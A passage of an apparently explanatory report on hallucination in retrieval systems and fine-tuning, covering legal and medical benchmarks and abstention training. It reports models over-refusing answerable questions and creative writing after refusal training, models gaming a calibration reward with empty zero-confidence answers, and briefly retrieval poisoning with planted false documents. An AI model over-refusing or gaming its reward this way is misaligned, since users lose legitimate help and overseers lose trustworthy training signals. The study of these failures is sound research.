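Another option is to have the model answer from each passage separately and take a vote, so that one false document gets one vote out of ten. This would fail if someone planted many false documents, and it would lose answers that depend on two passages together, such as the 72 hours in the hospital example.

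Kim and colleagues, Joren and colleagues, and Hintsanen tested their methods on irrelevant, missing or inconsistent text, not on deliberately deceptive documents, so their results are weak evidence of how well these defences would stop an attack. Controlling who can add documents doesn't require the model to detect false text. Chanda and colleagues' system searches only clinical guidelines, a standard textbook and published case reports, which are much harder to tamper with than a shared company folder or the open web. Restricting the sources doesn't remove outdated or mistaken documents, so someone still has to maintain the collection.

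### What readers do with a wrong answer that has a source

The last check is the reader who opens the answer's sources. Chanda and colleagues tested this check with 46 physicians, who each answered 16 questions. The physicians first answered alone, then saw the system's answer with its cited passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own.

Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from the physicians seeing the question a second time.

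When most of the physicians who rated a question thought at least one citation supported the system's answer, the answer was correct 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. But when an answer was wrong, citations that appeared to support it made it more persuasive.

| Situation | No citation seemed supportive | At least one seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, system right: switched to the right answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
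| Physician right, system wrong: kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

The second row is based on only 48 decisions, and the researchers didn't control which citations looked supportive. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing the answer, so those who already found a wrong answer convincing may have rated its sources more generously. The gap is still worth taking seriously because it is large, and because the physicians worked with skin conditions and had just read the cited text.

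The researchers hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks so that the physicians would judge only the text. Ordinary systems show those names, which could help a physician notice that a passage comes from an unsuitable source. But a respected name could also make a passage look authoritative when it provides no evidence.

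## How often legal research systems with retrieval still err

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three legal research products that use retrieval and found that they hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. The products came from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which have both advertised retrieval as the solution to invented cases. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive said in early 2024 that retrieval cut hallucinations in the company's Westlaw tool "to nearly zero".

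### The Stanford test of 2024

The researchers, most of them at Stanford, used 202 questions about American law. They registered the questions before testing the tools, so they couldn't pick ones the tools had failed. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice. Seventy had answers that depended on the court or the date, for example because a later decision had overturned a case. Thirty were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a mistake about the law.

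Magesh and colleagues graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source for a claim the source doesn't support. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete. A separate grader, who had only the written instructions, agreed with the original grade on 85.4% of a sample of 48 answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
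|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows that Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate only because it gave so few complete answers.

GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). All three tools did better, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because the prompt told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably added some wrong answers. When Westlaw or Ask Practical Law AI gave a direct answer, it was not significantly more reliable than GPT-4's.

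Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. If both tools made independent errors at the same rate per word, Lexis+ AI's 17% would become about 26% at Westlaw's length. Length could therefore explain roughly half the gap.

### What the vendors said

The first version of the study, from May 2024, covered Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's tool. Thomson Reuters objects in *AI on Trial* that it never meant Ask Practical Law AI for research into cases and statutes, and that it designed the tool to decline questions outside its collection of practice guides. This is a good explanation for the incomplete answers but a poor one for the hallucinations, since the tool should have declined those questions too.

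LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates at Double* (2024) reports that Thomson Reuters refused three requests from Magesh and colleagues for access to its Westlaw tool, then granted access once the study's results were coming out. The researchers added the tool, which Thomson Reuters had recommended, and found that it hallucinated about twice as often as the product the company had called unsuitable.

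LexisNexis said it had not been in contact with the researchers beforehand and that its internal tests showed a lower rate, according to Lerner, who covers legal technology for Law360 Pulse. Daniel Ho, one of the Stanford researchers, replied that companies are responsible for providing evidence for such claims. LexisNexis also used the study in its own publicity, promoting its lead over Thomson Reuters in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses at More Than Three*.

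Thomson Reuters also asked for realistic questions. Magesh and colleagues accept that their questions were hard and that the results don't estimate the error rate in ordinary use. Only the vendors know what lawyers type into these tools. But hallucination rates were nearly as high on general research questions as on questions about particular courts and dates, so unusual questions can't account for most of the errors.

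The percentages are now mainly of historical interest. LexisNexis released a second-generation tool soon after the test, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the study seems to cover older versions. But current products may not have solved the problem. In the later test by Fan and colleagues, about a third of the legal claims made by newer general-purpose models with web search failed a strict standard.

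### Real cases cited for things they do not say

Magesh and colleagues call an answer misgrounded if it is correct but cites a source that doesn't support it. Their example is the correct claim that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. Many of the errors they published are worse, because the tool cited a real case but got the law wrong.

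Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the claim that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has got back part of the loan money, but the Supreme Court held the opposite in that case. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against sleeping on state land and cited *Byrd v. State*, without mentioning that the court had struck the law down in that case. In a dispute about the online game Second Life, Westlaw's tool presented the defendant's announcement about players' property rights as the court's own view.

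Lexis+ AI also named a "notable" opinion by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. The case it cited is real, but another judge wrote the opinion. LexisNexis could truthfully call this citation hallucination-free in the narrow sense that it links to a real document.

Misused cases are harder to catch than invented ones because a lawyer has to find the relevant part of each case, work out whether the court was stating its own view, and check that no later decision has changed the law. Even a claim-level checker could approve the Missouri answer if it were given only the paragraph that describes the statute.

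Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software adds citations after writing the answer and leaves out any case that Westlaw flags as bad law. If so, the omission makes the error harder to catch, because the user never sees the flag.

### Eight systems on European law

Commercial tools don't show which passages the model reads, so researchers have built their own systems to study how errors arise. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) introduces 149 questions in English about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 168 in French about Luxembourg's civil code. GPT-4 wrote the questions and reference answers from the legal texts, and a legal expert checked them.

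The eight systems combined two search methods, BM25 and an embedding model called E5, with four language models. Each language model received ten passages of 600 tokens. A program split each answer into claims and counted a claim as hallucinated if neither the reference answer nor any retrieved passage supported it.

In August 2026, the same team published a closer analysis of these answers, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* The table gives the claim-level and answer-level hallucination rates.

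| System | GDPR, claims | GDPR, answers | Civil code, claims | Civil code, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 1.5% | 20.1% | 1.2% | 8.3% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 5.6% | 36.2% | 4.9% | 22.0% |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 2.9% | 30.9% | 4.1% | 15.5% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 3.0% | 20.1% | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| BM25 + Mixtral 8x7B | 3.4% | 20.1% | 16.4% | 41.1% |
| E5 + Mixtral 8x7B | 4.7% | 21.5% | 4.7% | 13.7% |
| BM25 + Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% | 29.5% | 17.9% | 45.8% |
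| E5 + Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 48.3% | 11.2% | 32.1% |

GPT-5's results on the GDPR depended a lot on the search method. The passages BM25 found supported 86% of the claims in the reference answers, while those E5 found supported 65%. With E5, 8.6% of GPT-5's claims were correct but absent from the passages, compared with 1.6% with BM25. GPT-5 seems to have filled the gaps from memory, and some of what it added was wrong.

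The very high rates for BM25 with Llama and Mixtral on the civil code call for more caution. A search should find the same share of the reference claims whichever model reads the passages afterwards, but BM25 apparently found about 91% when paired with GPT-4 or GPT-5 and only 65% when paired with Llama or Mixtral. The open-weight models probably received worse passages, which would make the comparison unfair. With E5, which found about 80% for every model, Mixtral's answer-level rate was 13.7%, compared with 41.1% with BM25.

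The low claim-level rates also don't count correctly copied rules that don't apply to the user's situation, an error that matters in law. For BM25 with GPT-5 on the GDPR, 49.6% of the claims matched the reference answer. Another 47.5% didn't, but weren't counted as hallucinations because a relevant passage supported them. Most of these may be harmless extra detail, but a rule that doesn't apply would also pass, whereas Magesh and colleagues would count it as a hallucination. The European rates therefore can't show that systems have improved since the Stanford test.

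### From wrong claims to wrong answers

BM25 with GPT-5 wrote an average of 17.9 claims per answer about the GDPR. If 1.5% of claims are hallucinated and the errors are independent, the expected share of answers with at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.015)^17.9 ≈ 24%

The published counts show 51 hallucinated claims in 149 answers, or about 1.9% of all claims. At that rate, independent errors would affect about 29% of answers. Errors affected only 20.1%, which suggests that they cluster. The clustering looks weaker when estimated from the 1.5% figure, which averages the error rates of individual answers and so counts a short answer as much as a long one.

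Only 30 answers contained an error, but 15 of those contained more than one, so a reader who finds one unsupported claim has reason to check the rest of the answer especially carefully.

The answer-level error rate doesn't account for how many claims each answer makes. E5 with GPT-4 and BM25 with GPT-5 both had errors in 20.1% of their GDPR answers, but E5 with GPT-4 made only 6.9 claims per answer, while BM25 with GPT-5 made more than twice as many.

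### A strict rate that is higher than the ordinary one

Das and colleagues also report a strict rate, which is meant to count only claims that the evidence contradicts. Under their definitions, every contradicted claim is also a hallucinated claim, so the strict rate should never exceed the overall hallucination rate. But it does in 5 of the 16 answer-level results. For BM25 with GPT-5 on the civil code, 8.3% of answers reportedly contain a hallucination of any kind, while 16.6% reportedly contain a contradiction.

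The discrepancy probably arises because the two rates come from different comparisons. Under the ordinary measure, a claim doesn't count against the system if at least one retrieved passage supports it. If the strict measure doesn't make the same exception, a claim taken from one passage can still count as contradicting the reference answer. Das and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy, so this explanation is an inference.

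The program is also very bad at recognising contradictions. When Das and colleagues compared its labels with a legal expert's, it was right about 2.6% of the GDPR claims it called contradictory, and it found only one of the seven real contradictions. On the civil code it was right 24.2% of the time. The strict rates are therefore weak evidence, including for the conclusion that GPT-5 contradicts the law less often than GPT-4.

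The ordinary rates are better but far from exact. When the program labelled a claim as neither supported nor contradicted, the expert agreed on 68% of the GDPR claims and 53% of the civil code claims.

### Questions that contain a mistake

A false-premise question assumes something untrue about the law. One example from Das and colleagues is a question about how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, so a good answer has to correct that assumption first. Retrieval can make this harder because the system searches for text about assessments and registries whether or not the rule exists.

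In the Stanford test, the tools were more accurate on false-premise questions than on any other kind. Lexis+ AI, for instance, corrected a user who assumed that negligence by an official can violate the right to due process. But the grading was more generous for these questions, since a refusal counted as correct if the tool reported finding no relevant sources. Some premises were also easy to doubt, such as the claim that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight meant for a solar panel.

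The European benchmark has only 13 false-premise questions, too few for a useful comparison. BM25 with Mixtral hallucinated on all five of those about the civil code, while BM25 with GPT-5 hallucinated on none of the 13. Das and colleagues then tested six of the systems on 142 questions written by an outside legal expert, including 57 with a false premise. The table shows the share of answers with a hallucination. Some of the question counts in brackets were calculated from the percentages.

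| System | GDPR, general (32) | GDPR, false premise (26) | Civil code, general (26) | Civil code, false premise (31) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 15.6% | 30.8% | 30.8% | 32.3% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 15.6% | 23.1% | 15.4% | 38.7% |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 21.9% | 23.1% | 11.5% | 9.7% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 0.0% | 11.5% | 7.7% | 6.5% |
| BM25 + Llama 3.1 8B | 34.4% | 53.9% | 30.8% | 41.9% |
| E5 + Llama 3.1 8B | 28.1% | 30.8% | 19.2% | 54.8% |

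False premises raised the rate in 10 of the 12 comparisons. With so few questions, most of the individual differences could be due to chance, but the overall direction is fairly convincing.

The expert's questions also changed which system looked best. Over all question types, BM25 with GPT-5 hallucinated in 22.5% of its GDPR answers and 33.8% of its civil code answers, up from 20.1% and 8.3% on the original benchmark. The rates for E5 with GPT-4 were 4.2% and 8.5%. Das and colleagues conclude that the main trends carried over, and Llama did remain among the worst, but a buyer relying on the original results would have chosen BM25 with GPT-5.

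### Experts and citizens

Each benchmark question also comes from an imagined legal expert, public official or citizen. Das and colleagues conclude that questions from non-experts are particularly challenging. This is true of BM25 with Llama on the civil code, where 80% of answers to citizens contained a hallucination, compared with 26% of answers to experts. BM25 with Mixtral showed a similar gap. But both systems seem to have received unusually poor passages.

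The systems hallucinated less often on citizens' questions than on experts' questions in 12 of 16 comparisons across all the systems and both laws. BM25 with GPT-5 hallucinated in one of 35 answers (about 3%) to citizens about the civil code and in about 12% of its answers to experts. This is likely because the citizens' questions were simpler, for example about the minimum age at which a child can consent to data processing. The samples are small, with only 20 citizens' questions about the GDPR.

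This benchmark can't show how real members of the public would do, because GPT-4 wrote its citizens' questions. People using a legal tool may leave out the fact that decides their case, as users in the medical study by Bean and colleagues left out symptoms.

### Canadian case law

*CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) tested retrieval on court decisions, where the relevant rule can be harder to find than in a legal code. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote questions based on real Canadian cases, phrased as lawyers or lay people might ask them. Law students and a paralegal wrote answers to the final set of 532 questions.

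One question came from someone whose former partner kept entering their home after being told to stay away. Two of the searches returned a decision about police officers who entered a suspect's trailer without permission. The decision's text matches the question in several ways, but the roles and the legal issue differ.

The researchers compared the system's answers when it could draw only on the cases the human experts had used with its answers when it had to search the whole collection. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged how many of each answer's claims the documents supported and how many agreed with the expert's answer.

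| Model | Supported by documents: experts' cases | Supported by documents: full search | Agreed with expert: experts' cases | Agreed with expert: full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.4% | 76.6% | 58.1% | 43.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 79.8% | 74.5% | 62.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 74.9% | 71.0% | 57.9% | 42.0% |

When the models had to find the cases themselves, their agreement with the expert fell by 14 to 16 percentage points, but the share of their claims with clear support fell by only 2 to 5 points. Even with the right cases, 20% to 25% of the models' claims lacked clear support. Better search would therefore bring the answers closer to an expert's but leave most of the unsupported claims in place.

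Low agreement doesn't always mean an answer is wrong. Several cases can support a sound answer, and when experts reviewed the search results for 30 questions, they found some useful documents that the scoring had counted as irrelevant. The models also wrote long answers with details that the experts had left out.

Zhao and colleagues estimate that between 8% and 29% of claims were hallucinated. The upper figure counts every unsupported claim in Qwen's full-search answers as a hallucination. For the lower figure, they checked small samples of unsupported claims and found that many were reasonable summaries that the automatic judge had failed to match with the text. In the sample with the fewest hallucinations, they made up about 40% of the unsupported claims. Multiplying that share by the lowest unsupported rate, 20%, gives 8%.

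That lower bound is uncertain because the 40% comes from 25 of Gemini's claims, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 59%. The 40% also comes from a different model and condition than the 20%. Applying it to Gemini's unsupported rate gives about 9%, and the same calculation for Gemma with the experts' cases gives about 12%.

The Canadian results also reverse the European finding about search. BM25 found 19% of the experts' documents in its top ten results, compared with 46% for the best system that searched by meaning. Differences in the questions probably explain much of this. GPT-4 wrote the European questions from the legal texts, so the questions likely share many words with those texts, whereas half of the Canadian questions imitate lay people. Zhao and colleagues also had BM25 rank whole decisions instead of shorter passages, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

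### Which errors retrieval removes

Retrieval works best against invented cases, the most common error in LawDistrict's count of court filings. A system that links each citation to a document in its database can check automatically that the document exists. But it can still make up what the document contains, as Westlaw's tool did when it described a paragraph that isn't in the federal bankruptcy rules.

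Magesh and colleagues compared the hallucinated answers with the documents each tool had retrieved and classified the likely causes, allowing more than one per answer.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source didn't apply (wrong court, wrong statute or overruled) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
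| The model misread or misreasoned | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Better search could prevent many of Lexis+ AI's errors, but fewer of Westlaw's, because Westlaw's tool often found useful sources but drew the wrong conclusion from them. Labelling each passage with its court, date and whether later cases have overruled it should help with sources that don't apply, but it won't stop a model from mistaking a party's argument for the court's decision.

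These remaining errors take a long time to find. Zhao and colleagues' annotators needed two to three hours to write answers to eight questions, or about 15 to 23 minutes each. Experts later needed more than an hour per question to check the documents that several systems had retrieved. A lawyer would normally check the output of only one system, which should take less time, but checking can still easily use up the time that the tool was supposed to save.

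## What fine-tuning changes, and where it fails

Harrow could fine-tune a model on its contracts to add facts, so that the model can state a notice period from memory. It could also fine-tune the model to change its behaviour, so that it replies "I could not find this" when it lacks the answer. These two effects are hard to separate, because a training example with an unfamiliar fact also teaches the model to answer when it could only guess.

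### Teaching a model new facts

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model a prompt x and a target text y, then adjusts the weights to make the target more probable. It minimises this loss:

loss = −(sum over the target's tokens of ln p(token | x, earlier tokens of y))

A token adds 0.11 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 90%, and 4.6 if the model gives it 1%. The least likely tokens, including those that state unfamiliar facts, therefore have the most influence on training. The loss has no term for whether the model had learned the fact before fine-tuning.

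In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured how fine-tuning affects a model's recall of facts it already knows. They asked PaLM 2-S, an older Google model, short questions such as "What is the capital of Toledo District?" They sorted the facts by how often the model answered correctly, fine-tuned it on one group at a time, and tested it on other questions. In the table, secure facts are those the model always got right before fine-tuning.

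| Model's answers before training | All questions, best stopping point | All questions, after 50 passes | Secure facts, best stopping point | Secure facts, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Right only at a higher temperature | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Never right | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

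After 50 passes through unfamiliar facts, the model got 44% of the secure facts wrong. It learned unfamiliar facts much more slowly than familiar ones, so stopping early avoided most of the damage. But it had learned few of the unfamiliar facts by then, so stopping early doesn't help a developer who wants to add them.

In mixed training sets, accuracy fell by about 0.8 points for every 10% of the set made up of unfamiliar facts that the model learned, and rose by about 0.7 points for every 10% made up of familiar facts that it learned. On seven kinds of question left out of the training set, every 10% of learned unfamiliar facts lowered accuracy by about 0.3 points.

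Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. They trained the models on 8,000 familiar and 8,000 unfamiliar facts. The smallest model's accuracy on other familiar facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unfamiliar ones. Without the unfamiliar facts, accuracy ended at about 96%, so those facts caused the loss, not fine-tuning itself.

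Self-distillation reduced the drop to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. This method adds a penalty to the loss when the model's output probabilities move away from those of an earlier copy. Training only the attention layers also protected the old facts, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones. That would suit a developer who wants to change only the model's behaviour.

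Ordinary training data seem to do less harm. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 15,000 general instructions, its accuracy on familiar facts fell only 2.6 points, though this left it 7.4 points below the highest accuracy in any of their runs.

### Why new facts displace old ones

Kaplan and colleagues invented places and taught a model which country each was in. Some names combined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Training on a million facts with combined names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, compared with at most 4 points for a million facts with random identifiers.

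They conclude that new facts interfere with old ones that the model represents in a similar way. The experiment is strong evidence that the model hadn't run out of storage. It is weaker evidence against the older explanation that training on unfamiliar facts teaches the model to guess. A random identifier also marks a question as unusual, so the model could have learned to guess only when it saw one.

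In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used invented biographies to study how learning new facts causes hallucinations. The biographies contained four kinds of fact, such as university and year of birth. When all the training facts of one kind were new, accuracy on that kind fell by more than half, even for people the model already knew about. A small number of new facts did more harm when they were the only training facts of their kind than when the same number were mixed with familiar ones. Specialised training could easily create this problem, for example when a company trains a model on its own product codes. Adding a few familiar facts late in training reduced the damage substantially.

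All these experiments used short questions, invented biographies or general instructions. They don't show how much damage to expect from training on contracts or clinical guidelines.

### Training a model to refuse

The simplest way to teach a model refusal is to replace the target answers with "I don't know" for questions it gets wrong. Gekhman and colleagues tried this on a training set in which half the facts were unfamiliar. The share of test questions the model answered fell from 100% to 58.7%, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8%. Per 100 questions, it gave about 35 fewer wrong answers and 7 fewer right ones. Its accuracy on the questions it answered also held up after 50 passes over the training set, so the new targets prevented much of the damage from unfamiliar facts.

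Training a model to say "I don't know" can also sharply reduce its right answers. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this training called R-Tuning. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and changed the target to "I don't know" if none was right. Across four sets of factual questions, Qwen2.5 7B's wrong answers fell from an average of 61.4% to 11.3%, but its right answers also fell, from 22.7% to 9.8%.

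On school mathematics, a model trained with R-Tuning declined 91.3% of the questions and got 2.4% right, down from 83.0% before training. Over-refusal was probably only part of the cause, because fine-tuning on the correct answers alone, without any refusals, also cut accuracy to 16.3%. Training on the model's own written reasoning kept it at 79.5%. The model may therefore have stopped working through problems and then learned from R-Tuning to decline those it could no longer solve.

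A developer can instead remove unfamiliar facts from the training answers. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) used a stronger model to split each training answer into claims and write five questions about each one. They sampled two replies per question from the model they planned to train. If that model couldn't recall a claim consistently, they rewrote the answer without the claim, or turned the answer into a refusal if too little remained.

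The method was tested on Qwen3 4B by asking for biographies of 500 people. The model made 2,561 supported claims, down from 5,061 with ordinary fine-tuning, while unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000. It refused 252 of the 500 requests, up from 4. The published factuality score rose by 42 points, but it counts every refusal as fully supported, so it greatly overstates the improvement in the biographies the model did write.

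In a further experiment, Becker and colleagues kept the number of refusals in the training data the same and varied which facts the other answers contained. The model refused 214 of the 500 biographies when all the facts were familiar, 13 when half were unfamiliar, and 4 when all were unfamiliar. Unfamiliar facts in the training answers can apparently cancel out explicit training to refuse. The control isn't perfect, because the answers with more unfamiliar facts also contained fewer claims overall.

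The rewritten data caused over-refusal too. On one test, the model's refusal rate rose from 51% to 79% on unanswerable questions, but it also rose from about 24% to 47% on answerable ones. In an instruction-following test, the model refused 30 of 541 prompts, and most of those 30 were requests for creative writing. Much of the change therefore looks like a higher threshold for answering, with only a small improvement in telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

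The order of training can also matter. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), models lost much of their general ability and factual accuracy when they learned to refuse harmful requests before learning to refuse questions whose answers they didn't know, but not when the order was reversed.

### Rewarding abstention

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Wei and colleagues' method, TruthRL, gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected reward is:

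p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

This is above zero, the reward for abstaining, only if p is above 50%. It is the same rule as a 50% confidence threshold stated in the prompt, but here it shapes the weights instead.

Training compares several answers to the same question and favours those that score above the group's average. Suppose a right answer scores +1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0. If a model answers eight times, with two right, four wrong and two abstentions, the average is −0.25, so training makes abstention more likely. With four right and two wrong, the average is +0.25, so training makes abstention less likely. If abstentions also scored −1, they could never beat the average, and training would never favour them.

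The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over four sets of factual questions. The model abstained on the rest.

| Training | No retrieval: right | No retrieval: wrong | With retrieval: right | With retrieval: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 37.7% | 54.1% |
| Supervised, correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 41.1% | 58.9% |
| Supervised, with refusals (R-Tuning) | 19.9% | 33.5% | 40.1% | 48.8% |
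| Reinforcement, no credit for abstaining | 36.7% | 63.3% | 52.2% | 47.7% |
| Reinforcement, TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 44.4% | 18.8% |

Without retrieval, TruthRL removed about three-fifths of the wrong answers and lost about one right answer per 100 questions, a much better tradeoff than R-Tuning's. On a subset of questions that almost no method got right, the TruthRL model abstained 84.5% of the time, while some other models answered nearly all of them wrong.

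Wei and colleagues also changed the reward for abstaining. If that reward is a, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when p, the probability that the answer is correct, is above (1 + a)/2. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 therefore correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. With these rewards, the model abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of the questions in CRAG, the question set used for training. Raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 prevented 3.6 wrong answers per 100 questions but also lost 6.1 correct ones.

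They conclude that a reward of zero works best. But a reward of zero trains the model to maximize their main score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. A hospital that considers a wrong answer three times as bad as a missed one would want a different reward. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* points out that a fixed penalty builds one threshold into the model, so weighing errors differently generally requires retraining.

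### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another approach trains the model to state how confident it is, so that each user can choose a threshold afterwards. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) presents a method called RLCR. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it, the reward for an answer with stated confidence q is:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected reward is highest, at p², when the stated confidence q equals the true probability p that the answer is right. If that probability is 60%, the expected reward is 0.36 for a stated confidence of 60%, but only 0.20 for a stated confidence of 100%. The expected reward also rises with accuracy, so training encourages both more accurate answers and better confidence estimates.

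*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same formula by averaging the abstention reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A model trained this way should therefore do reasonably well at any threshold a user picks.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. When trained with only the penalty for inaccurate confidence, the model in *Beyond Binary Rewards* learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of zero, which earns a perfect score. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports a similar failure in Qwen3 4B, which abstained on about 94% of questions, including 93% of the easy ones. Another version of the reward brought this down to 29%.

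The shape of the penalty also matters, because a logarithmic penalty can favor a wrong answer over an honest attempt. If a model has a 50% chance of being right, its expected reward for an honest attempt is about −0.19. It would get zero for giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* also reports that models trained to abstain gave less accurate confidence estimates than those trained with RLCR. An abstention reward teaches the model only whether its confidence is above or below the threshold. It can also stop the model from attempting hard questions, and so from learning to solve them.

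### When training for reasoning raises hallucination

Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding only correct final answers. This encourages guessing, as right-or-wrong benchmarks do. In the TruthRL experiments, such a reward reduced abstention almost to zero. Without retrieval, Llama's rate of right answers rose by 4.6 points and its rate of wrong answers by 10.2.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested models on mathematics problems that lack the information needed to solve them. Standard reinforcement learning could cut models' refusal rate on these problems by more than 80%. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable reversed much of this drop, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

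The effect may spread beyond the training subject. In *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), a model trained only on mathematics became more likely to hallucinate the use of software tools.

Comparisons of released models give conflicting results on whether reasoning training increases hallucination. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) found much higher hallucination rates on three benchmarks in models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B than in counterparts without large-scale reasoning training. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning generally reduced hallucination. It notes that DeepSeek-R1 improved on SimpleQA, while OpenAI's o3 hallucinated more than earlier models.

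The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) treats the effect of reasoning training on hallucination as unsettled for models that have had the full sequence of training. Experiments that test one model before and after reasoning training are better evidence than comparisons of released models, which differ in many other ways. These experiments show that rewarding only correct answers can raise hallucination, and that a modest change to the training data can undo much of the increase.

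### Training on retrieved text with distractors

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to use retrieved text better. RAFT, a 2024 method, fine-tuned models on questions paired with useful documents and distractors. Some examples contained only distractors, but the target was still the correct answer. These examples can help a model memorise a fixed collection, but they also train it to answer without evidence.

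The later paper *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) instead uses a refusal as the training target when the system lacks the knowledge to answer. Becker and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by David Thulke and others, in which removing training answers that the retrieved text didn't support made a retrieval system more faithful.

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InfoMem*, extended this kind of training to long inputs. Their model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, reads 5,000 tokens at a time, keeps notes of up to 1,024 tokens, and answers from the notes alone. They trained it on 512 questions, each with 200 documents that were mostly distractors. A right answer earned 1 point plus or minus an adjustment based on how useful the notes were:

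gain = (ln p(right answer | question, notes) − ln p(right answer | question)) / number of tokens in the answer

If the notes raise the probability of every token in the right answer from 10% to 60%, the gain is ln 6, or about 1.8. The table shows scores on four long-document tests.

| Training | CorpusQA | LongMemEval | RULER questions | MRCR, eight requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 14.6% | 5.6% | 13.3% | 0.26% |
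| Reward for right answers only | 16.4% | 10.0% | 34.7% | 0.06% |
| InfoMem | 19.5% | 12.8% | 36.8% | 0.28% |

Most of the large gain on RULER came from ordinary rewards for right answers, and the notes added about 2 points. The model was still very weak and had practically no ability on MRCR. Han and colleagues report task scores, not hallucination rates, so the experiment doesn't show whether the wrong answers were inventions or omissions.

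When Han and colleagues rewarded notes that made the question easier to predict, rather than the answer, the model learned to copy the question into its notes. They also warn that InfoMem may favour notes that support the expected answer but omit important qualifications. For Harrow, such notes might include the 90 days in clause 14 but omit the fee in Schedule 4.

### Fine-tuning compared with retrieval

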